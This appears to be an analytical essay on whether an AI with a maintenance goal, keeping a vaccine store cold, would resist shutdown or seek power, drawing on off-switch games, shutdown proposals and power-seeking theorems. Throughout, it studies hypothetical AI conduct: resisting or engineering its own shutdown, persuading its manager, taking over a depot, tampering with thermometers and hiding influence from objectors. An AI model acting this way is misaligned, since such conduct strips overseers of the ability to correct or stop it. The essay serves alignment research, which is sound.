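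In the store example, whether the AI prefers to prevent, allow or cause its own shutdown depends on what replaces it. Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of letting the stock spoil in a given year. The chance that the manager switches it off at the start of the year is 5 per cent if it tries to prevent this, 20 per cent if it does nothing, and 100 per cent if it causes the shutdown. The table gives the total chance that the stock spoils.

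| What cools the store after a shutdown | AI prevents shutdown | AI leaves the button alone | AI causes shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (100% chance of spoiling) | 5.95% | 20.8% | 100% |
| A simple thermostat (5%) | 1.2% | 1.8% | 5% |
| A better AI (0.5%) | 0.975% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

An AI that minimized spoilage would resist shutdown in the first two cases and seek it in the third. It would be indifferent only if its replacement were exactly as reliable as it is. Thornley's second theorem suggests that this indifference is rare in agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful.

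These calculations treat the manager's decision as a random event, like a power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows why this assumption matters. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to stop it. If the human's choice has nothing to do with whether the action is good, the robot never does better by letting the human decide. But a manager usually has a reason for switching off an AI. If the robot aims to benefit the human but is unsure whether its plan would do so, the human's choice gives it useful information.

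Suppose the AI plans to keep cooling the store during an electricity shortage. It believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the hospital, and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −40 because an operating theatre needs the power. Acting immediately is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average. If the AI waits for the manager to decide, and the manager stops the plan only when it is harmful, the average is 9. If the manager makes the wrong choice with probability e, the average is 9 − 13e, so the AI should wait as long as e is below about 31 per cent. But if the AI were certain that its plan was worth 10, any chance of a mistake by the manager would be a reason to bypass the off-switch. An AI whose only goal is to keep the store cold is in that position, because it has no doubt about what it should achieve.

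An uncertain agent doesn't always defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off-switch to a toddler travelling alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the human and the AI have different information, the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, the AI might know that the replacement thermostat is faulty but be unable to convince the manager. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain robot will defer readily but be too inefficient to be useful. The store's manager, for example, wouldn't want to approve the compressor every time it starts.

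### Three wordings of the goal

A designer might word the AI's task in one of three ways: "the store stays cold", "keep the store cold while you are in charge", or "whoever runs the store keeps it cold".

The first gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expects its replacement to do worse. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that arguments like Thornley's leave out the effect of being *asked* to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. A request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an AI may also care about respecting people's wishes. Because a real AI may have other goals too, we shouldn't assume that every AI given this task would resist. But the objection doesn't help if the AI cares only about the temperature. Such an AI would ignore the news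 that the hospital no longer needed the vaccines. It would respond to a request only if it learned something about the temperature from it, for instance that it had been misreading the thermometer.

With the second wording, whatever happens after the shutdown doesn't count, so the AI seems to have no reason to resist shutdown and no reason to hand over control well. But this depends on how the AI is scored. If it earns a point for every hour in the band while it is in charge, it can earn more by staying in charge longer. If it loses a point for every hour outside the band, its best move before a heatwave may be to get itself switched off.

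Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing both incentives by training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible lives, of the same length. Trained this way, the AI would prefer a year with no spoilage to a year with some, but it would have no preference between any one-year life and any two-year life, however good or bad either was. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent would act as if it couldn't affect when it was shut down, even if it had a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

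Thorstad replies that this neutrality makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collecting coins can press a button to get three more moves, which lets it reach a second coin. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand coins. In the store, a neutral AI might let its own software licence lapse, because it wouldn't make any effort to keep running. The second wording also gives the AI no reason to leave spare parts for its successor.

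Taken literally, the third wording requires the same thing as the first, since both are met if the store is cold, whoever runs it. But the third makes the successor's success an explicit part of the task, which gives the AI a clear reason to hand over well. Suppose the AI leaves spare parts, clear instructions and a well-tested thermostat, and this lowers the thermostat's chance of failure from 5 to 1.5 per cent. The AI's benefit from resisting shutdown then falls from 0.6 percentage points to less than 0.1. Even a small disadvantage, such as losing the manager's cooperation over repairs, could outweigh that. A good handover reduces the incentive to resist shutdown, much as a battery reduces the incentive to influence the grid.

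The best objection is that the manager may want to close the store for good. Nobody would then run it, so the AI would have a strong reason to resist, as the first row of the table shows. The AI could also hand over to a copy of itself, in which case switching off the original would change nothing. *Human Control* (2023) deals with copies by counting an AI as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too. A designer could deal with both problems by changing the wording to "by whoever the manager appoints, for as long as the manager wants a store". But the easiest way for the AI to meet its goal might then be to persuade the manager not to want a store.

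## Does having no end date add an incentive of its own?

Having no end date adds an incentive if some risk of permanent failure remains in every period, because a longer future then makes protection more valuable. If the disturbances have a maximum size and the AI can counteract the largest one, a fixed amount of cooling keeps the stock in the band forever, and having no end date adds almost no incentive. Step 3 of the argument, that every possible disturbance matters over an unlimited time, is therefore true of only some stores.

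### Disturbances with a maximum size

Let x be the number of degrees by which the stock is above 5 °C, or below it if x is negative. The band then runs from −3 to 3. In each period the AI reads x and chooses a response u, and then a disturbance d arrives, so that

x(next) = x + u + d.

Suppose neither u nor d can exceed 1 degree in either direction, and the AI always pushes the stock back towards 5 °C as far as it can. In the worst case, the stock is at the edge of the band, with x = 3. The AI cools it by 1 degree, the disturbance warms it by 1 degree, and x ends at 3 again, still in the band. The same is true in every later period.

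A longer task requires a stronger response, but only up to a point. If the stock starts at 5 °C, the AI can go three periods without responding. To be sure of lasting 11 periods, it needs a response of up to 0.8 degrees, and for 101 periods it needs 0.98. To last indefinitely it needs 1 degree, so a compressor that could cool by 5 degrees would add nothing.

Control engineers call a region like this band a robust control invariant set. From any starting point in it, some policy keeps the state inside it forever, whatever permitted disturbances occur. Viability theory, which mathematicians have developed since the 1970s, covers similar questions for a much wider range of systems. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. If the kernel is empty, every course of action eventually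 takes the system outside those limits. The regulating set that Virgo and colleagues use in their theorem applies the same idea to an agent whose policy is already fixed.

In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) proved that if any policy can keep the state in a region forever, even one that changes over time, then a policy that never changes can do it too. This counts against the idea that an endless task calls for ever more control. There may be many such policies, and a designer can choose among them for other reasons. Bertsekas had simplicity and stability in mind, but the designer of an AI could choose the policy that interferes least with other people.

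Bertsekas also showed that an agent may be able to last for any finite number of periods but not forever. Suppose the AI can order any number of spare compressors on the first day but can never order again, and one compressor wears out each year. Ten compressors last ten years, but no finite number lasts forever. The longer the AI's horizon, the more reason it has to hoard compressors. A yearly delivery of one compressor would remove that reason, because the same small order would then work every year.

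Suppose the disturbances are slightly too large, so that d is either 1.1 or −1.1 with equal chances, while the maximum response stays at 1. Each further disturbance in the same direction then moves the stock another 0.1 degrees from the target, and it leaves the band after a run of at least 21. With hourly periods, this takes about 360 years on average, but it will happen eventually. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that, when random disturbances have a maximum size, a system has some chance of staying in the band forever if and only if the band contains a region that no possible disturbance can push it out of. The band here has no such region. Raising the maximum response from 1 to 1.1 would create one, and any further increase would be useless.

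The critical size of the disturbances also depends on how the store behaves without control, as *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) shows for linear systems. If half of any deviation disappears in each period without help, a response of 1 degree is enough for disturbances of up to 2.5 degrees. If deviations instead grow by half in each period, the limit is only two-thirds of a degree, and widening the band doesn't raise it. A store that is stable without help can therefore need much less control.

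### Disturbances without a maximum size

Hot weather has practical limits, but fires, floods and wars can exceed anything the AI could prepare for. Even ordinary variation may have no strict maximum. Suppose the disturbances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the AI can fully cancel the previous deviation in each period. The stock still leaves the band in about 0.27 per cent of periods, or about once every 15 days if a period is an hour. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) note in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that with disturbances like these, the probability of staying safe over an infinite horizon is zero.

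If better insulation halves the standard deviation, the average time between failures rises from 15 days to about 58,000 years, but the probability of lasting forever is still zero. A hospital would consider the store useless before the change and perfect after it, so whether an AI would keep seeking protection after that depends on what its goal rewards.

### A constant risk of permanent loss

Suppose that in each period there is a chance p that the stock spoils, and that nobody can ever replace it. A period in the band is worth 1 and a period outside it is worth 0. The stock starts in the band, and the chance that it is still there t periods later is (1 − p)^t. With a discount factor of γ, the total value is

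V = 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The last step sums a geometric series. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the value is 1/p, the expected number of periods in the band. The table shows what the AI gains by cutting the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

| How the AI counts success | Value at 1% | Value at 0.1% | Gain | Value with no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods only | 9.6 | 9.96 | 0.4 | 10 |
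| 365 periods only | 97 | 306 | 208 | 365 |
| No end date, discount factor 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 10 |
| No end date, discount factor 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 409 | 1,000 |
| No end date, no discounting | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | Unlimited |

An AI with no end date and a discount factor of 0.9 gains far less from the protection than one whose task ends after 365 periods. The gain depends on how much weight the AI gives the distant future, and leaving out the end date increases that weight only if the AI discounts slowly.

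The discount factor and the chance of survival enter the formula only as a product, so discounting has the same effect as an extra risk. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance in each period that the task ends for some unrelated reason, such as the hospital closing. The AI gains little by reducing p once p is small compared with 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, cutting p from 1 per cent to zero is worth only 0.8 of a period.

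That small gain is still a gain. If protection costs the AI nothing, even a very impatient AI will take it.

A constant failure rate also means that the store's chance of surviving another period doesn't depend on how long it has already survived. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that only a constant rate has this property. Real systems may not fail at a constant rate, though Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that AI agents do as they work through a task, which would give each agent a half-life. By the same mathematics, a store with a failure rate of 1 per cent per period has an even chance of lasting 69 periods and an 80 per cent chance of lasting 22.

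Ord gave up this hypothesis in 2026, when newer analyses suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data on success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish such a fall, because a mixture of constant rates looks the same. Suppose half of a company's stores have a failure rate of 1 per cent per period and the other half 0.1 per cent. The average is 0.55 per cent at first, but after 500 periods it is 0.11 per cent among the surviving stores, because nearly all of them are of the safer kind, even though no store has become safer. An AI that concluded from these figures that its own risk was falling would be mistaken.

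### Failures that the store can recover from

Now suppose a failure lasts one period, after which the hospital restocks the store. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the stock is in the band 99 per cent of the time. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent raises this to 99.9 per cent, which adds an average of 0.009 of a period in the band for every period that passes.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the kind of loss it involves. The benefit makes up for a one-off loss of 9 after 1,000 periods, so an AI with no end date and no discounting would always accept that loss. It would accept any other one-off loss, however large, provided the benefit lasted forever. With a discount factor of 0.999, the benefit is worth exactly 9 in total, so the AI would be indifferent. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth only 0.09.

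A running cost is worthwhile only if it is below 0.009 per period. This is true for a task of any length, because a longer task multiplies the cost and the saving equally. A long horizon therefore favours protection with a one-time cost, such as insulation. Influence over a grid operator usually has a running cost, since staff change and the AI has to keep persuading them. But a permanent contract for priority, or a change to the rules about who can switch the AI off, would have a one-time cost, so the preference for lasting investments is not always harmless.

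Many failures do more damage than one lost period but less than a permanent loss. If the hospital needs 100 periods to replace the stock, the store is in the band about 50 per cent of the time at a failure rate of 1 per cent, and about 91 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The lower failure rate therefore saves 0.41 per period, compared with 0.009 when each failure loses only one period. The next table gives the highest worthwhile running cost in each case, as a fraction of the value of one period in the band. Where the loss is permanent, the AI bears the running cost only until the loss happens.

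| Consequence of a failure | Highest running cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| One period lost | 0.009 |
| 100 periods lost | 0.41 |
| Permanent loss, discount factor 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Permanent loss, discount factor 0.999 | 0.82 |
| Permanent loss, no discounting | 0.90 |

A patient AI facing a permanent loss would give up most of the value of each period to make the loss less likely. If the hospital can restock within one period, the same AI would give up less than 1 per cent of that value. Keeping a reserve of vaccines at another hospital could therefore weaken the AI's incentive more than any improvement to the refrigerator.

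Whether a loss is permanent also depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is "keep this batch cold", any spoilage is permanent, but if it is "keep a usable stock", the AI can recover by ordering more. Likewise, a shutdown is a permanent loss under the AI's goal only if nothing else takes over the cooling.

### The goal of never failing

An AI might instead care only about whether the stock ever leaves the band. The AI scores 1 if the stock never leaves and 0 if the stock leaves even once, however late. This is an all-or-nothing reading of the formula □φ (always φ).

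With a constant failure rate p, the chance of lasting t periods is (1 − p)^t, which falls towards zero as t grows. The chance of lasting forever is therefore zero whether the rate is 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or one in a billion, so an AI with this goal would be indifferent between these rates. It can succeed only if the rate keeps falling, or if it reaches zero, as in the store whose disturbances have a maximum size.

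The rate also has to fall fast enough. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the failure rates in successive periods, all below 1. The chance of never failing is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The chance of surviving every period is above zero if and only if the failure rates add up to a finite number. If the sum is infinite, the chance is zero, because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), so the product of the 1 − p terms is at most e raised to minus the sum. If the sum is finite, the rates after some point add up to less than 1. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the AI has some chance of surviving every period after that point. It also has some chance of surviving the finite number of periods before it.

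A store whose failure rate in period t is 0.01/t² has a 98 per cent chance of never failing, because the rates add up to about 0.016. A rate of 0.01/t also falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the chance of never failing is zero. The difference would be hard to notice in practice, because with hourly periods the second store would still have about a 72 per cent chance of lasting as long as the universe has existed.

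In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asked what it would take to preserve something forever, such as the data on a hard drive. Suppose each drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. The owner adds one drive every year and replaces any that fail by copying the data from a survivor. The data then have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever.

The vaccine store could use backup coolers in the same way, and would have to keep adding them forever, but very slowly. Suppose each cooler has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a given period, the stock spoils only if all of them fail in the same period, and the AI repairs them afterwards. To keep the chance of spoilage in period t down to 0.01/t², the store needs two coolers in the first period, eight in the thousandth and 14 in the millionth.

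This depends on the coolers failing independently. Eubanks points out that any constant risk of losing all the copies at once, such as a comet striking the Earth, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. A flood with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year would do this to the store, since it would reach all 14 coolers. The AI could add a second site, and later one in another country. But the manager could still decide to close every site, however far apart they were. Once the AI has dealt with the independent failures, the remaining threats to its goal are the large, shared ones, which include people such as the manager.

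Eubanks contrasts making many copies with being a single intelligent system as ways to survive. A single system can't rely on copies, so it has to keep getting better at predicting its surroundings. Eubanks remarks, without trying to prove it, that learning to control an environment is in practice a good way to predict it. This is close to the step from modelling to control in the argument for power-seeking. In Eubanks's survival game, a player can sit out any round that looks dangerous, but an AI that has to keep vaccines cold in every period doesn't have that option.

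Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) discuss a goal similar to never failing in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that an advanced agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfies people, and then take over the process that provides it. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose reward depends on a camera seeing the number 1. The agent would keep trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever, and could always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans". In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extend the worry about agents that thwart human control to long-term planning agents in general.

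The argument that an agent that "could always use more energy" would want all of it assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get energy and that more energy always lowers the risk. An agent that had to give up something for each extra defence would eventually stop adding them, unless it cared only about never failing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss myopia, which amounts to a low discount factor, as one proposed remedy, though they have concerns about it. In the formula above, a low discount factor reduces the gain from protection but doesn't remove it.

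A pharmacist who says that the stock must "never" get warm probably doesn't mean it literally. Keeping it cold for the next 50 years would be enough, and a constant risk of one in a thousand each year gives a 95 per cent chance of that. Protection has to keep improving forever only if the designer takes "never" literally.

### When more control stops helping

So far, protection has always lowered the failure rate. In the standard mathematics of control, extra power at least does no harm. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that if a controller can keep a system within some set, it can still do so after gaining more possible responses, because it can ignore the new ones.

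Real additions are harder to ignore. A second compressor can leak refrigerant even when switched off, and a link to the grid operator's computers gives attackers a way in. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) discuss a similar problem for civilization as a whole. They find that humanity can survive indefinitely only if its total future risk is finite, so staying forever at today's level of technology, with today's risks, would eventually be fatal. But they also consider "transition risk", the danger of developing each new technology. If every upgrade to the store had a 0.1 per cent chance of spoiling the stock during installation, an AI that kept upgrading forever would certainly spoil it eventually.

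Suppose the store starts with a failure rate of 1 per cent. Each new measure halves what remains of the original risk but adds 0.05 percentage points of its own, through faults, mistakes or objections from the staff. One measure brings the total down to 0.55 per cent, and four bring it to 0.26. A fifth raises it to 0.28. An AI that wanted only to minimize the failure rate would stop at four, even if further measures took no resources. A longer horizon would justify spending more resources on the first four measures, but it gives the AI no reason to add a fifth.

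There is some evidence that current AI agents do worse when they have more to handle. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task and found that accuracy fell even on the early steps that both versions shared. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' failure rate rises as a run gets longer, and that success can collapse within as few as 16 self-directed steps. An agent like this could make a store less safe by starting to manage the store's suppliers.

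This limit gets weaker as AI gets more reliable. If each measure added only 0.005 percentage points of new risk, the AI would stop after seven measures instead of four, with a failure rate of about 0.04 per cent. A more capable AI would also be better at hiding its influence from people who might object, which would reduce the added risk further.

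## What do the theorems about power-seeking say about maintenance goals?

The theorems show that agents with most possible goals would gain from keeping more options open. A maintenance goal can be an exception, because an AI that can already keep its store in the band forever gains nothing from extra options. If some risk of failure remains, the theorems imply that the AI has a reason to seek power, but that reason weakens as the risk shrinks.

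### Power as average achievable value

The best-known result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. For any reward function, meaning a rule that gives each state its reward, the agent's best policy achieves a certain value from its current state. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average of these best values over many reward functions:

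Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here s is the state, R(s) is its reward, V(s) is the total value of the best policy from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect its present state. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors. One leads to room A, which the agent can never leave. The other leads to a hall, from which the agent must go on to room B, C or D and stay there. Every place has an independent random reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Room A has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

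A far-sighted agent cares almost entirely about the room where it ends up. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent chooses the hall three times in four. A less patient agent also cares about the period it spends in the hall. With these rewards, the chance that the hall is the better choice is 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. This is 50 per cent for an agent that looks only one step ahead, 72.5 per cent when γ is 0.9, and close to 75 per cent when γ is near 1.

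The general proof relies on symmetry, so it doesn't need uniform random rewards. If a reward function makes room A the best of the four, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the hall the better choice. Every reward function that favours A therefore has a partner that favours the hall, so A can be the better choice in at most half of the arrangements of the same rewards. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and the hall is the better choice in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues are counting arrangements in this way when they say that a result holds for "most" reward functions.

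The proof works at every discount factor only if the options behind one door include a copy of the options behind the other, with the same timing. Few real environments meet this condition. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1, the copy only needs to cover the final states or cycles. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on lets it reach many final states or cycles. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while escaping leaves thousands of possible endings.

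Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, since it couldn't repair it. Vaccines are similar, because an agent can warm a cold batch at any time but can't restore a spoiled one. Having more options isn't always optimal, either. In another of their examples, one move leaves three resting places within reach and has a power of 3/4, while a second leaves only two and has a power of 2/3. The second is still better for two-thirds of the random reward functions, because it reaches those two places sooner.

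### A maintenance reward in the same rooms

The four rooms can stand for four permanent ways of running the vaccine store. Room A is the present arrangement. The hall is a regional depot that the AI could take over, after which it could choose arrangement B, C or D. The reward is 1 for each period in which the stock is in the band and 0 otherwise. Each arrangement either keeps the stock in the band or doesn't, so there are 16 possible combinations.

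| Arrangements that keep the stock in the band | Combinations | Best choice for a far-sighted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | Keep A |
| A and at least one other | 7 | Either |
| At least one other, but not A | 7 | Take over the depot |
| None | 1 | Either |

Taking over the depot is the better choice in seven of the 16 combinations, the worse choice in one, and makes no difference in the other eight, as the theorem would lead one to expect. But a hospital tries to build a store that works rather than choosing one at random, and in the eight combinations where A works, taking over the depot is never the better choice.

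This holds generally because the reward can't exceed 1 per period, so an AI that can stay in the band forever already gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). If the takeover involved a single warm hour, an AI that counted every hour would be worse off. If it involved none, the AI would be indifferent, and any small penalty would be enough to keep it from taking over. But if the present arrangement works only 99 per cent of the time and one of the others works 99.9 per cent, a far-sighted AI has a reason to take over the depot, in line with the earlier calculations about failure rates.

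Turner and colleagues' measure gives the same result if the average includes only the maintenance reward. A store that can stay in the band forever then has a power of 1, the maximum, no matter how little else the AI can do. They similarly note that shutdown has the most power of any state if the only goal is to be shut down.

They also prove that an agent maximizing its average reward tends not to settle permanently in any one state. Shutdown is one such state and a store that stays at exactly 5 °C is another, so a goal of holding that temperature is one of the exceptions to the tendency.

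*The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a hindrance to an AI's goals, stresses that the theorem covers most reward functions, not all. It also notes Turner's argument that trained policies don't optimize reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The maintenance reward gives no such incentive if the store is reliable enough, so part of the difficulty is building a reliable store.

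### Useful or worth pursuing?

An agent shouldn't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims but isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. Likewise, an AI that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

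Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that pursuing power would be catastrophic only if agents took it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. On Thorstad's reading, Turner and colleagues prove at most that agents tend to avoid being shut down, and only conjecture that far-sighted agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

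Turner and colleagues concede much of this, writing that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Still, an AI that avoids a justified shutdown has a serious fault, even if no catastrophe follows.

Both objections are somewhat weaker when the task is upkeep. The milk errand is urgent, so any detour delays it. Keeping a vaccine store cold indefinitely is not urgent in this way. If the equipment runs by itself, an AI can spend months seeking influence over the grid while the stock stays cold. Thorstad's restraint about banks comes from other values, which an AI that cared only about temperature would lack. It would refrain from seeking power only if power offered no gain or if seeking it put the vaccines at risk.

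### What follows from counting goals?

Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions can predict anything. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If the designer adds a Dreamland with 100 resting places to the four rooms, the best of the 104 places is in Dreamland for about 96 per cent of reward functions. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there.

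If so, the danger is easy to remove. If not, that must be because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But then we can infer little about what agents prefer from the number of states, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown loses its basis too.

A defender of Turner and colleagues can answer that people train AI systems to affect the outside world, so the resulting goals are more likely to distinguish between outcomes there than between imaginary sheep. This is a plausible reason to count the outside states separately, but it depends on facts about training that are not part of the theorem.

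The dispute doesn't arise with a maintenance goal. If the vaccines warm up while the AI is in Dreamland, all of Dreamland's 100 states have a reward of 0, so the AI has no reason to go there. For the same reason, the depot wouldn't become more attractive if it offered 100 arrangements instead of three, as long as the current one already worked.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. Someone who wants to help an old lady across the street could have had the opposite values and wanted to rob her, but that doesn't make the person likely to rob her, or even lucky not to want to. Similarly, a reasonably trained agent that can learn values didn't get its goal by drawing from all possible rearrangements.

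Training can still go wrong. If an AI had the rewards for 5 °C and 20 °C swapped, a tester would notice within hours, but testers can miss mistakes that don't affect the AI's behavior during the test. For example, an AI might value a thermometer reading of 5 °C instead of cold vaccines, or value the hours it spends in charge. It would behave as intended until it had a chance to tamper with the thermometer or prevent a shutdown. To estimate this danger, a designer would need to know which goals fit the training equally well, and they can't learn that by counting every possible goal.

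Gallow's result is compatible with Turner and colleagues' result, because Gallow compares individual plans and Turner and colleagues compare groups of plans that start in the same way. Gallow imagines an AI called Sia with random desires about how the whole history of the world should go. For any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If Sia can commit to a complete plan, the same is true of any two plans. In the four rooms, Sia is as likely to prefer a plan that ends in A to one that ends in B as the reverse. But three of the four plans begin with the hall, so Sia is three times as likely to choose the hall first as not.

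Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards choices that allow more choices later, and would tend to keep its present desires and to prefer acts that leave less to chance. It tends to favour predictable acts because a gamble's value is an average of several random values, which is seldom as high as the best single value or as low as the worst. In one example with three acts, the most predictable has about a 38 per cent chance of being the best and the least predictable about 29 per cent.

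Gallow argues that none of these tendencies is the same as seeking survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

An AI whose only goal was to keep the vaccines cold would do the opposite. It would take the safe option if that option kept them cold for good and the AI's destruction would let them warm. It would put no value on having more choices later. It would share Sia's preference for certainty, but only about the temperature, so it would accept a backup cooler that started at random moments if the vaccines stayed within the required range. It would also resist being retrained for another job if its replacement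 would do worse at keeping them cold, unless its goal was worded to remove that incentive.

### How much risk is power worth?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney models agents as having preferences over final outcomes, without assuming that they add up rewards over time. The agents choose between "lotteries", which assign a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

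Tarsney makes this precise in four ways. In the simplest, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose it, although some agents will have no use for the extra lotteries. A stricter definition requires the larger set of lotteries to extend the smaller one in every direction, as more money might if it made success at any aim a little more likely. Practically every agent would choose this kind of power, because it could take whichever old lottery it liked best and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The other two definitions make the same comparisons after swapping outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues swap rewards.

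The result about extending the range in every direction doesn't apply when an agent can already make some set of outcomes certain, because no probability can exceed 1. This exception covers an AI that can guarantee a temperature between 2 and 8 °C, but it may not cover one with a 99 per cent chance of success. Tarsney's approach therefore leads to the same distinction as the four rooms example, between a store that can't fail and one that can.

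Gallow regards some results of this kind as uninteresting because, if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, it is obviously useful, in the same way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that an agent that strictly prefers more power will also accept some cost or risk to get it, so we can infer something about how it will behave.

Suppose the store's AI cares only about whether the stock stays in the band all year, and the chance of this is 99 per cent. It would accept up to a 1 per cent risk of spoiling the stock in return for complete control over every outcome. An AI with only a 5 per cent chance of achieving some ambitious goal has much less to lose, so it would accept up to a 95 per cent risk of failure for the same control.

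A long horizon can remove this caution. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of success each year and cares only about lasting 100 years without a failure, its overall chance is about 37 per cent, so it would accept up to a 63 per cent risk. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for such control.

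Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely.

| Agent | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it favours one outcome |
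|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine of the ten outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one of the ten is good | 11% | 25% |

The agents need different kinds of power, so we can't predict both choices by asking which option gives more power. An AI with a wide temperature band accepts most outcomes, so it mostly needs protection against a few bad ones, which a battery or a reserve of vaccines at another hospital can provide. If the pharmacist insisted on exactly 5.0 °C, the AI would accept far fewer outcomes and would have more use for control over the details of its surroundings.

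### Is variety a kind of power?

The law of requisite variety is about how many responses a regulator has. The measure of power closest to this is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later observations:

Empowerment = maximum of I(A; O).

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, O is what it observes a chosen number of steps later, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. In Shannon's terms, this maximum is the capacity of a channel in which the agent's actions are the message and its sensors are the receiver. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

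Suppose the AI can turn a compressor on or off, and each choice leads to a different temperature an hour later. The AI's empowerment is then 1 bit, the same as its variety of responses. With four settings that lead to four different temperatures, both are 2 bits. The measures differ when several responses have the same result. Over two hours, the on/off compressor allows four sequences of "on" and "off", or 2 bits of variety. But running it only in the first hour may give the same final temperature as running it only in the second. The AI can then produce only three temperatures, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits.

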